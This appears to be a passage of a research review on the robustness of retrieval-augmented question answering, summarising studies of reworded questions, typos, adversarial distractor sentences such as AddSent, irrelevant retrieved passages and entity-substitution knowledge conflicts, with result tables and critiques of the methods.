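Li and colleagues looked for this effect in retrievers, including several built from large language models. They measured nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top of the first ten results. On MS MARCO, where questions average 6.0 words, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the score by 22 to 27% and paraphrasing lowered it by 13 to 20%. On HotpotQA, where questions average 17.6 words, paraphrasing lowered it by only about 3%.

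Small wording changes can still hurt retrieval when questions are long. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark of reasoning-heavy searches rather than short factual questions, with queries that average roughly 90 to 820 tokens, depending on the task. Replacing one to three words with synonyms slightly raised the nDCG@10 of GTE-Qwen2, a general-purpose retriever built from a language model, from 23.3 to 24.5. The same edits lowered the score of ReasonIR, a retriever trained for reasoning-heavy searches, from 24.1 to 18.7.

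Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in two other reasoning retrievers. When they misspelt a word in MS MARCO questions, DIVER and ReasonEmbed lost about 27%. Three general-purpose retrievers built from language models (Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE) lost only 6 to 12%, and Contriever lost about 42%. Perçin, Cao and Jang and their colleagues all used Contriever in at least some experiments, so those results probably overstate how much typos would hurt a newer general-purpose retriever. Synonyms hurt retrievers of every kind, and those built from language models had much less of an advantage than they did with typos.

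### Retriever or reader?

A drop in final accuracy doesn't tell us which component failed. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, separated the two by varying the question given to the reader and the question used for retrieval independently:

| Question given to the reader | Passages retrieved with the misspelt question | Passages retrieved with the correct question |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt | Both components receive the error | Only the reader receives the error |
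| Correct | Only the retriever receives the error | Neither receives the error |

They tested misspelt questions from HotpotQA and NQ, with Llama 3 and Qwen2 as readers and BGE as the dense retriever. The reader and the retriever each received either the misspelt or the corrected question, in all four combinations. Accuracy was lowest when both received the misspelt question and highest when both received the corrected one. Correcting it for either component alone also improved accuracy, so the misspellings harmed both retrieval and reading.

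Perçin and colleagues instead tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as readers, asking the same questions with only correct passages and with no passages. Typos greatly reduced accuracy when the models answered from memory. With correct passages, accuracy mostly recovered, especially when only 10% of the words had typos. A passage that spells a name correctly may let the reader work out which name the question meant.

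Vague wording also hurt the models when they had the right passages. Redundant wording had little effect on reader models for NQ and HotpotQA, but caused large drops in performance on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, both with and without passages.

Cao and colleagues attribute more of the problem to retrieval. On PopQA, rewording lowered accuracy by an average of 22.5% in relative terms with RAG and by 10.8% when models answered from memory. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questions a model can answer from memory are probably about better-known people and things, which may be easier to recognise in unusual wording. Their test of a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages, supports their conclusion more directly. It improved retrieval by 16.6% on reworded questions, compared with 7.4% on originals. The first retriever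 had evidently found some of the missing evidence but ranked it too low.

Jang and colleagues found that spelling errors led adaptive RAG systems to skip a necessary search in up to 9.4% of cases, particularly with the larger model. A better retriever can't fix this because the system doesn't call the retriever in these cases.

### Whether larger models are steadier

Performance dropped less for larger readers under some edits. On NQ with typos, the relative drop shrank from 15.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested (3 billion parameters) to 7.7% for the largest (72 billion). On PopQA with harder wording, it shrank from 22.4% to 16.3%.

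Cao and colleagues say that the gap widens with model size for questions translated into Afrikaans and back, but their figures show this only on PopQA, and only slightly, with a drop of 32.9% for the smallest Qwen model and 33.7% for the largest. On NQ, Qwen's drop narrowed from 30.7% to 24.3%, and the largest Llama and Gemma models also lost less than the smallest ones. If the retriever misses the relevant passage, a larger reader can compensate only if it learned the answer in training. This may explain why the drop did not shrink on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects.

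Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate but not more robust. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing Llama-3.1-8B with QwQ-32B, which differ in training and reasoning as well as size, so it can't isolate the effect of size. Li and colleagues compared retrievers within the Qwen3 family and found that larger ones tended to be steadier.

GPT-4o mini was the only closed model that Jang and colleagues tested. With Search-o1, it scored 27.0% on original questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 14.6% on human rewrites, but on SQuAD the difference was only one percentage point. None of the readers in these comparisons is a 2026 frontier model. A stronger model might recognise a misspelt name and correct it before searching, but we can't tell from these results how often it would.

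### When a reworded question no longer means the same

The main objection to these tests, which some published examples support, is that some rewrites change the question, so the system may be right to change its answer. Li and colleagues swapped two words in "who plays the doc in back to the future" and got "who back the doc in plays to the future", which few people would understand without the original. Their synonym example replaces "come out" with "arriving out". Perçin and colleagues deliberately made some questions vague, for instance by replacing "rapper" with "artist", but kept the original reference answer. Their results for vague questions therefore mix oversensitivity with reasonable uncertainty about what the question means.

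Cao and colleagues ran the most thorough check. They discarded rewrites whose vector similarity to the original was 0.7 or lower, then had two annotators examine 250 of the remaining questions. Overall, 94.67% kept the original answer, and the rate ranged from 86.7% to 100% across different groups of rewrites.

This lets us estimate how much of the drop in accuracy faulty rewrites could explain. Suppose 13.3% of rewrites no longer have the original answer, and they fall evenly on easy and hard questions. Even if the system got all of them wrong, its accuracy would drop by only about 13.3% in relative terms. After translation, accuracy fell by 22 to 27% on EntityQuestions and NQ, the two datasets the annotators checked, which is well above that. But the drops of 4 to 5% for polite questions are small enough for a few faulty rewrites to explain.

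The automatic filter is less reassuring because a similarity threshold can let through an edit that changes the answer, such as replacing "first" with "second" in the Moon question. It can also remove harmless rewrites that change the question's vector a lot, which may be the most likely to make a dense retriever fail. For typos and translations, the annotators rejected any rewrite with more than two character edits to a name. That limit alone would still allow "Austria" to become "Australia", which takes two edits.

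Jang and colleagues had two of their own team check 100 machine-made rewrites. One accepted 96 and the other 98. The sample covered six kinds of edit, so it had about 17 of each if they were equally common. If all the rejected rewrites were spelling errors, which is possible, a substantial share of the misspelt questions would be faulty. Zhang, Sun and colleagues assumed that the errors they introduced preserved the meaning because they kept the error rates low. That is a weak argument for names and dates, where one wrong character can change the person or year.

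Human rewrites can also change the answer. Jang and colleagues showed volunteers the answer and asked for rewrites that it would still fit, but the instructions also allowed them to drop or add information. The original question about the two directors calls for a film title ("Which film"), while the human rewrite begins "Who was born first", which most naturally calls for a person's name. A system that gave only the correct director's name would be wrong under the original reference answer. A better check would be to ask people to answer each reworded question without seeing the original, and to keep only the rewrites for which they give the reference answer.

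## Adding text that should not change the answer

Another kind of answer-preserving edit keeps the question's wording and adds text that doesn't answer it. The added text may be a sentence in a passage or a whole passage among those retrieved. In systems that use a long conversation as the search query, it can also be an off-topic message in that conversation.

### The AddSent attack

Much of this work builds on AddSent, Jia and Liang's main adversary for SQuAD. It makes a misleading sentence in four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

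1. AddSent alters the question so that a sentence built from it can't answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with close neighbours in a space of word vectors. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It works out which of 26 types the correct answer belongs to and takes the one fake answer listed for that type, in this case "Central Park".
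3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out versions that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

The sentence then goes at the end of the passage. AddSent tries every approved version on the system and keeps the most damaging one, whereas AddOneSent picks one at random and needs no access to the system.

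AddAny adds text that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time with other common words or words from the question, keeping the replacement that most lowers the system's expected F1. This can take thousands of queries per example and requires access to the probabilities the system assigns to different answers. AddCommon is a variant that uses only common words.

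Jia and Liang tested 1,000 examples. Their four main models were two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, neural readers from 2016. The table gives average F1. The model averages for AddOneSent come from the published scores of the individual systems.

| Added text | Four main models | All sixteen models | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
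| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |

With AddOneSent, the fairer comparison with people, the sixteen models lost 28.8 points on average and people lost 3.4.

### Why the models fell for it

When the four main models answered correctly at first and then failed on AddSent, they took their new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people who made mistakes. The models had evidently treated a sentence about NBC's foreign business as if it were about ABC's domestic business, which is overstability in the wider sense described earlier.

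The failures would be weaker evidence against the models if the added sentences really did answer the questions. Jia and Liang checked 100 failures of one BiDAF system and found only one added sentence that could be read as answering the question. In that sentence, AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

The questions this system still got right under attack also suggest word matching. Of these, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of the failures. AddSent always changes at least one word, so a short question has little in common with the added sentence. If it changed the title in "Who wrote *Emma*?", the added sentence would share only "wrote" with the question. The altered ABC question still shares "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" with the original.

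Exact phrase matches also helped the models. The question shared a run of four words with the original passage in 41.5% of the successes and 21.0% of the failures. Such a match can make the true sentence look more similar to the question than the fake one does. Question length can't explain the difference, since shorter questions contain fewer four-word runs and should have had fewer matches. The models seem to have got many answers right by choosing the sentence that most resembled the question, which also made them fail on others.

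AddAny and AddCommon are harder to interpret. Their word strings are meaningless, so the errors can't come from confusing one meaning with another, and AddCommon lowered scores a lot even though its strings did not deliberately include words from the question. AddAny's strings also relied on quirks of individual models. Strings built to fool one Match-LSTM system cut its F1 to 7.6, but the stronger BiDAF system still scored 60.9 on them. AddSent sentences chosen against the same Match-LSTM system cut that BiDAF system's F1 to 39.1, which shows that they exploited a weakness the models shared.

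### The attack on later models

Developers have kept using these examples. Meta ran them on three sizes of Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, 2026) used AddSent on ELECTRA, a model from 2020. Their best version, trained on AddSent examples, reached 89.9% EM under attack and 90.7% on ordinary SQuAD. They report that this closed 94.9% of the gap between the two scores. The gap was therefore presumably about 16 points before, which suggests that the attack still worked on a newer model without that training, though the model had at most 110 million parameters.

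A related attack also worked on GPT-4. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added whole fake paragraphs that laid out a plausible but wrong chain of facts for a multi-hop question. With two fake paragraphs, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9, and with four it fell from 91.1 to 77.0. The experiment covered only 250 examples, and the two starting scores differ by four points, so the drops are only rough estimates of the effect. These results don't show whether AddSent would work on a frontier model from 2026.

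### Passages that don't contain the answer

In open-domain question answering, the retriever can supply distractors without anyone adding them. For a question such as "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?", it looks for passages that resemble the question, and some of these don't answer it.

- A random passage might list versions of the Android operating system.
- A topically related passage might describe the programme's ratings without naming any actors.
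- A near-miss passage contains something that could pass for the answer. One example is a passage about an actor called Jason who played a character called Cooper.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) report that Llama-2-13B answered a question correctly from memory but got it wrong when given a passage about Cooper.

Published labels are often broader than these three. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) call any top-ranked passage without the answer "distracting". Their example for a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse is a passage that gives the colour of his wife's horse, which is a near miss. The label also covers passages that offer no candidate answer. Passages that state a wrong answer raise a separate problem, because the system has to choose which text to rely on.

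Whether the right passage is still there also matters. Yoran and colleagues replaced it, which tests whether a model can ignore the text it is given and answer from memory. They used 500 questions from each of five datasets (fewer where a dataset was smaller). Random passages lowered scores by more than 10 points on average. Even the top Google result lowered scores on two datasets, one with yes/no questions that need unstated reasoning steps and one that asks for rough numerical estimates.

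The model answered some NQ questions correctly from memory but incorrectly when given a passage. In these cases, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but only 37% of the time when it was random. So a passage can mislead a model without containing the wrong answer. Yoran and colleagues inspected 240 apparent errors across three datasets by hand and judged that the passage had caused the mistake in 73% of them.

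### How many passages, and where

Cuconasu and colleagues instead kept the right passage and added others around it, using 10,000 NQ questions. The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy in per cent. The question comes after all the passages, so the right passage is next to it when placed last.

| Passages added | Distracting, right passage first | Distracting, right passage last | Random, right passage first | Random, right passage last |
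|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 47.3 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 38.0 | 31.1 | 52.2 |
| 14 | 25.8 | 41.2 | 35.3 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 23.5 | 37.8 | 34.7 | 55.9 |

A single distracting passage lowered accuracy by more than 10 points wherever it was placed. Putting the correct passage in the middle of 18 distracting ones reduced accuracy to 18.0%.

The last column attracted the most attention because adding 14 random passages made accuracy slightly higher than adding none. In a more realistic test, adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Even passages from Reddit and strings of random words helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random text may stop the model from concentrating its attention on too few words, but they did not settle on an explanation.

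The 56.4% in the first row was already suspiciously low, because a model given only the right passage should have found far more of the answers. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect and traced most of it to the prompt. The original instructions were to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer. The output was cut off after 15 tokens, and the prompt was plain text, without the chat format the model was trained on. Mazuryk and colleagues used the chat format, dropped both instructions and allowed 100 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the right passage alone and then with 14 random passages before it.

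| Model (7 to 8 billion parameters) | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 81.3 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 → 67.9 | 87.0 → 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 → 72.4 | 85.7 → 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 → 68.6 | 85.7 → 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 → 52.3 | 87.1 → 86.8 |

With the original prompt and only the right passage, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs consisted of placeholder text, such as underscores followed by "extract max 5 tokens". Adding random passages suppressed this behaviour, which is why they seem to help Llama 3 so much under that prompt. With the revised prompt, they lowered every model's score, by at most 2.6 points.

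The new prompt can also bias the scores. It allows answers of up to 100 tokens, which have more chances to contain the reference answer, and this probably accounts for some of the higher scores. Under a third prompt, which asked for short answers and allowed the model to say it was unsure, adding 14 random passages raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered Llama 2's by 5.0. Differences this small depend as much on the prompt as on the passages.

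*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) also found no benefit. In its experiments, adding five passages to the right ones lowered correctness, however similar the added passages were to the question.

Mazuryk and colleagues applied their revised prompts only to random passages, with the right passage last. The prompt may therefore also explain part of the large losses found with distracting passages in 2024. Position may also matter less in practice than in these arranged tests. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that its effect was marginal with real search results, because an unfavourable position weakens the effect of distracting passages as well as relevant ones. Rearranging the passages to suit the model worked no better than shuffling them.

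### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replace the broad labels with a score. They give a model a question q and a passage p that doesn't answer it, and tell the model to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

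They call a passage hard if its score is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2. Then they put one such passage next to the right one, in both orders, and measured accuracy on NQ. The table gives accuracy with the right passage alone (in per cent) and the percentage points lost with each kind of distractor:

| Model | Right passage only | Lost with a weak distractor | Lost with a hard distractor |
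|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The drop was largest for the 3-billion-parameter models, but increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family reduced it by less than one point.

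Some of the test passages came from retrievers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. For example, one question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to Claude's distractor, many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B answered with that film. Among the passages Claude wrote, those that hedged a wrong answer in this way were the most distracting on average, and those that only covered a related topic were the least.

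Amiraz and colleagues found that the models ranked passages similarly, and they argue that distraction is largely a property of the passage. But models with similar rankings can still differ greatly in how often a given passage misleads them. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Another weakness of the score is that it counts a model as distracted if the model answers from memory instead of following the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this affects all passages for a question about equally, so the ranking within a question stays valid. But the cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2 are the same for every question, so some "hard" passages may be harmless ones attached to questions the model could already answer from memory. In that case, the table understates the effect of truly misleading passages.

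### An unrelated message in the search query

Irrelevant text can also reach the retriever. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on technical troubleshooting rather than factual questions. Their main dataset has 826 synthetic support cases based on Microsoft's Windows Server documentation. The query is the conversation so far in an open case, and the system has to find closed cases with the same cause and solution. A search counts as a hit if it retrieves at least one such case among up to five results. Their system, also called RAFT, searches summaries of the stages in each closed case, whereas ordinary RAG searches pieces of the raw text.

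They gave both systems identical altered queries, after 30% and 60% of the conversation. The table shows the change in hit rate from the clean query, in percentage points:

| Change to the query | Ordinary RAG, 30% | Ordinary RAG, 60% | RAFT, 30% | RAFT, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters in 2% of longer words | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 40% of later updates removed | −1.1 | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
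| One unrelated turn added | −25.9 | −49.3 | −11.1 | −9.4 |

The typos and the unrelated turn had very different effects, but the two edits also differ greatly in size. The typos affected a far smaller share of words than the 10 to 25% in some of the earlier tests on factual questions. A turn in this dataset averages about 270 tokens, so an unrelated turn adds about that much off-topic text.

The size of the addition can't explain why ordinary RAG lost more at 60%, because by then the query contains about six genuine messages instead of three, which ought to dilute the unrelated one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't explain the larger loss, and they caution that their results concern noisy queries on one benchmark, not noise in the collection being searched. The experiment measures only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many final answers would have been wrong.

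### Distractors that never occur in practice

Nobody would write that "the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution", so one could object that failing on such a sentence is no evidence of how a system performs in use.

The objection is right about error rates. Users wouldn't necessarily see an F1 near the 36.4 measured under AddSent, because the loss in use depends on how often distractors appear as well as how much damage they do. Artificial tests can also mislead in the other direction. In 2024, adding random passages appeared to help, which suggested filling the prompt with unrelated text, but the benefit largely disappeared with a better prompt.

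AddSent can still diagnose a model's weaknesses even if the added sentence is unnatural. If a model can't tell a statement about NBC from one about ABC, its high score on ordinary questions must come partly from passages where it didn't have to. Jia and Liang also note that resistance to attack can be a goal in itself, as in spam detection. Someone may deliberately add a sentence that would never occur by accident.

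The errors that AddSent provokes are also more relevant to open-domain question answering than to the task it was built for. A SQuAD paragraph seldom contains two statements that differ only in a name, but a retriever searching millions of passages for text that resembles the question will often find such statements. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and that adding a reranker made the top ones even more distracting. Reranking, which recovered missing evidence for reworded questions, thus also brings in harder distractors.

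Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) found at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results for over 60% of questions. If they define "highly distracting" as Amiraz and colleagues do, and the right passage is also present, losses of 5.9 to 11.5 points on 60% of questions would lower overall accuracy by roughly 4 to 7 points. This estimate is rough because real results may contain several distractors or lack the right passage.

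A tester can measure the loss directly by taking distractors from the system's own search results and comparing accuracy with and without them. The main difficulty is making sure that the distractors lack the answer. Amiraz and colleagues excluded passages that contained the reference answer and passages that a separate model classified as implying it. Without the second check, a passage that gives the right answer in different words would count as a distractor.

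## Changing the facts in the passage

A distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged, but testers can also change the answer in the passage so that the text contradicts what the model learned in training. This is one kind of knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes two others, one in which passages contradict each other and one in which the model's memory is inconsistent and produces different answers to different wordings of a question.

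### Entity substitution

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" with a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The test has five steps.

1. A program that recognises names checks that the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. "Germany" qualifies, and questions with other kinds of answer drop out.
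2. The program picks a replacement, in this case another location, "Taiwan".
3. It replaces every mention of Germany in the passage with "Taiwan", which becomes the expected answer.
4. The tester gives the reader the question and the edited passage directly, bypassing the retriever. Only questions that the reader answered correctly with the original passage count.
5. Exact match sorts each output into one of three groups: the substitute ("Taiwan"), the original ("Germany") or anything else.

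In the published example, the model still answered "Germany". The edited passage no longer contained that name, so the answer came from parametric knowledge.

The replacement can come from several sources. The table uses the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose answer is Saint Peter. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind themselves, judging whether the new name fitted the sentence grammatically and whether a person reading the passage would pick the expected answer.

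| Substitution | Source of the new name | Example | Fluent | Expected answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity | Same type, with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus | Same type, from the dataset's other answers | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | A different type | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |

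Alias substitution is a control because it creates no conflict and either name is correct. Readers still gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of 40 such answers, 40% were the original answer in different words, so part of this apparent instability came from exact-match scoring.

The main score is the memorisation ratio:

M = p(original) ÷ (p(original) + p(substitute))

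Here p(original) and p(substitute) are the shares of questions for which the reader gives each answer. In one set of results, a reader gave the original answer for 17% of questions and the substitute for 47%, so M was 27%. M excludes the remaining 36%, for which the reader gave some other answer. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers after corpus substitution and found that almost half did not appear in the passage. In one case, the edited text said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the reader answered "the oiled bird".

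### Memory, model size and retriever quality

Longpre and colleagues trained a T5 reader (a language model from 2019) on NQ, and it relied on memory mostly for questions close to its training data. M was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the training data, and 1.5% on test questions whose answers did not. This matches the earlier overlap results, in which systems did best on questions they had effectively seen before.

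Larger reader models more often gave the answer they had memorized instead of the one in the altered passage. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, M rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers occurred in training.

The retriever used in training also affected M, even though the test bypassed it. M rose when Longpre and colleagues trained readers on lower-ranked passages, which contain the answer less often. This makes sense, since when the answer is missing from the passage, a reader can reduce its training error only by memorising. Readers that copy their answer from the passage almost never gave the memorised answer, but they still picked a wrong part of the text at least 15% of the time.

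Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with up to 100 retrieved passages and replaced the answer in all of them. Their reader was Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads many passages together. The table shows results on NQ, in per cent:

| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Original answer | Substitute | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
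| 1 | 1 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 3.6 |

The fourth row suggests that overriding the model's memory does not take a large number of altered passages, because a reader trained with 100 passages rarely fell back on memory even when it received only one. With 100 passages in training, the answer was available for 88.7% of questions, compared with 48.5% for a single passage, so the reader had less need to memorise answers. The number of passages in the test made more difference on TriviaQA, where the same reader had an M of 13.3% with one passage and 8.5% with 100.

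### What a substitution leaves behind

Replacing a name can produce text that no careful reader would trust. For example, changing "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917 makes the claim implausible, because Taiwan was then under Japanese rule, and the rest of the passage may still mention Berlin or the Kaiser. In another edited passage, the country had "1000 sq metres farmers". A model may be right not to follow such text.

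This is clearest with type swaps, which replace the answer in the passage with one of a different type. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, the reader model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. They point out that this is reasonable when the passage is so implausible, and that it may give some protection against crude misinformation.

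For corpus substitution, human grading gives a rough estimate of the effect of faulty edits. People picked the expected answer for 82% of edited passages and 91% of originals, a relative drop of about 10%. The reader model followed the passage 47% of the time. If faulty edits affected it equally, they would explain about 10 of the remaining 53 percentage points, so they probably don't explain most of its failures. But people who know they are doing a reading exercise may accept an absurd sentence more readily than a model would.

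Testers can avoid leftover traces by having a language model write a whole passage in support of the false answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models followed such passages about 96% of the time in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), and attributes the difference from entity substitution to the coherence of the text. Jeripity Venkata also writes that models in the 2021 experiments ignored the passage 47% of the time. This seems to be a mistake, because Chen and colleagues' summary gives 47% as the share of answers that followed the passage. The 49-point gap that Jeripity Venkata discusses is also consistent with that figure, since it equals 96 minus 47.

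Even when read correctly, the two results can't show the effect of coherence alone, because the experiments also used different models. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges not comparing substituted and fluent text on the same questions.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by giving the same model plausible and implausible contradictions. GPT-5.2, told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. Plausibility clearly mattered, but the drop from 89.2% to 33.7% is hard to interpret because the questions came from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable. GPT-5.2 may sometimes have switched to another defensible answer.

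### When only some passages disagree

Real search results seldom all contain the same falsehood. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it. Their reader gave the original answer for 52% of NQ questions and the substitute for 25%, compared with 59% and 15% on TriviaQA. They concluded that models use parametric knowledge to settle conflicts between passages.

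The artefacts suggest a second explanation. Unaltered passages are more coherent, so a reader might prefer them even if it has not memorised the answer. When Chen and colleagues used more realistic alternatives, such as answers from an outdated version of Wikipedia, the preference for the original answer weakened. That fits the second explanation, although memorisation may still contribute.

The reader also relied on only a few passages. On average, 16.7 of the 100 passages contained the answer to an NQ question. When Chen and colleagues altered all but the three that received most of the reader's attention, the reader still gave the original answer 69% of the time.

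They also edited passages to remove support for any answer. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, they changed "the 1995 Bills won" to "the 1995 Bills did not win". When they negated every sentence that contained the answer in this way, the reader still gave the original answer 71% of the time with 100 passages. Passing a substitution test is therefore weak evidence that a reader understands the passage, since the reader can pass by copying whatever name is in the right place.

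Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, studied naturally occurring conflicts between search results. They took questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. Crowdworkers then checked whether different results suggested different answers, and found that they did for about 25% of the questions. For example, the results suggested several release dates for Kendrick Lamar's first album, including dates in 2003 and 2011.

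The table gives EM in per cent. The published tables call the first model GPT-4o, but the description of the experiment says GPT-4o mini.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, told to use majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1 | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0 | 42.5 | 44.9 |

All three models did worse on questions with conflicting results, but the first two columns cover different questions. Questions beginning with "how" led to conflicts almost 40% of the time and may be harder anyway, so the conflicts may not cause the whole gap. The last column tests the crowdworkers' most common rule, which was to trust the answer with the most support. The percentages imply 207 questions with conflicts, so the rule changed each model's score by only four or five questions.

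### Measurements on current models

Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models on 450 questions from PopQA. In the simplest version, a single false sentence preceded the question. One such sentence named the director of *Breaking Bad* as John Farrow, a film-maker who died decades before the series was made. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in per cent. The last column covers 100 of the questions.

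| Model | False sentence only | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. The three closed models' results therefore depended almost entirely on the instruction. They could usually ignore the sentence but did not do so by default.

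The models often couldn't answer the questions correctly even without the false sentence, so some of the apparent conflicts were not real. GPT-5.5, for example, answered only 62.0% correctly. But this can't explain its score in the first column, because on questions it had answered correctly, it still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the prompt included its earlier answer.

The second column comes from a longer conversation that included the model's own answer as an earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes the lower rates to the model having already committed to an answer. But the next message also began by saying that a new source disagreed, which may itself have made the models less likely to accept that source. GPT-5.5 followed the altered passage for 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about popular ones, so familiarity with a fact made some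 difference.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) limited its test to facts the models could already recall, keeping 86 multiple-choice questions in health, psychology and economics that each of five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote documents supporting a wrong answer. Across all five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro), the document's answer was chosen in most cases. The models were much more resistant to FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are more obvious. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the rates may not carry over to open-domain questions.

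### What the right answer would be

Whether following a false passage is a failure depends on what the reader is for. Suppose the passage says that the United States fought Taiwan. The same output can pass or fail, depending on the standard:

| Output | Follow the passage | Give the true answer | Report the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Germany | Fail | Pass | Fail |
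| The passage names Taiwan, but it was Germany | Depends on the marking | Pass | Pass |
| No answer, because the sources conflict | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Whether the third output is marked correct can depend on the marking rule. Exact match would reject it under either of the first two standards, but a rule that only checks whether the output contains the reference answer would accept it under both.

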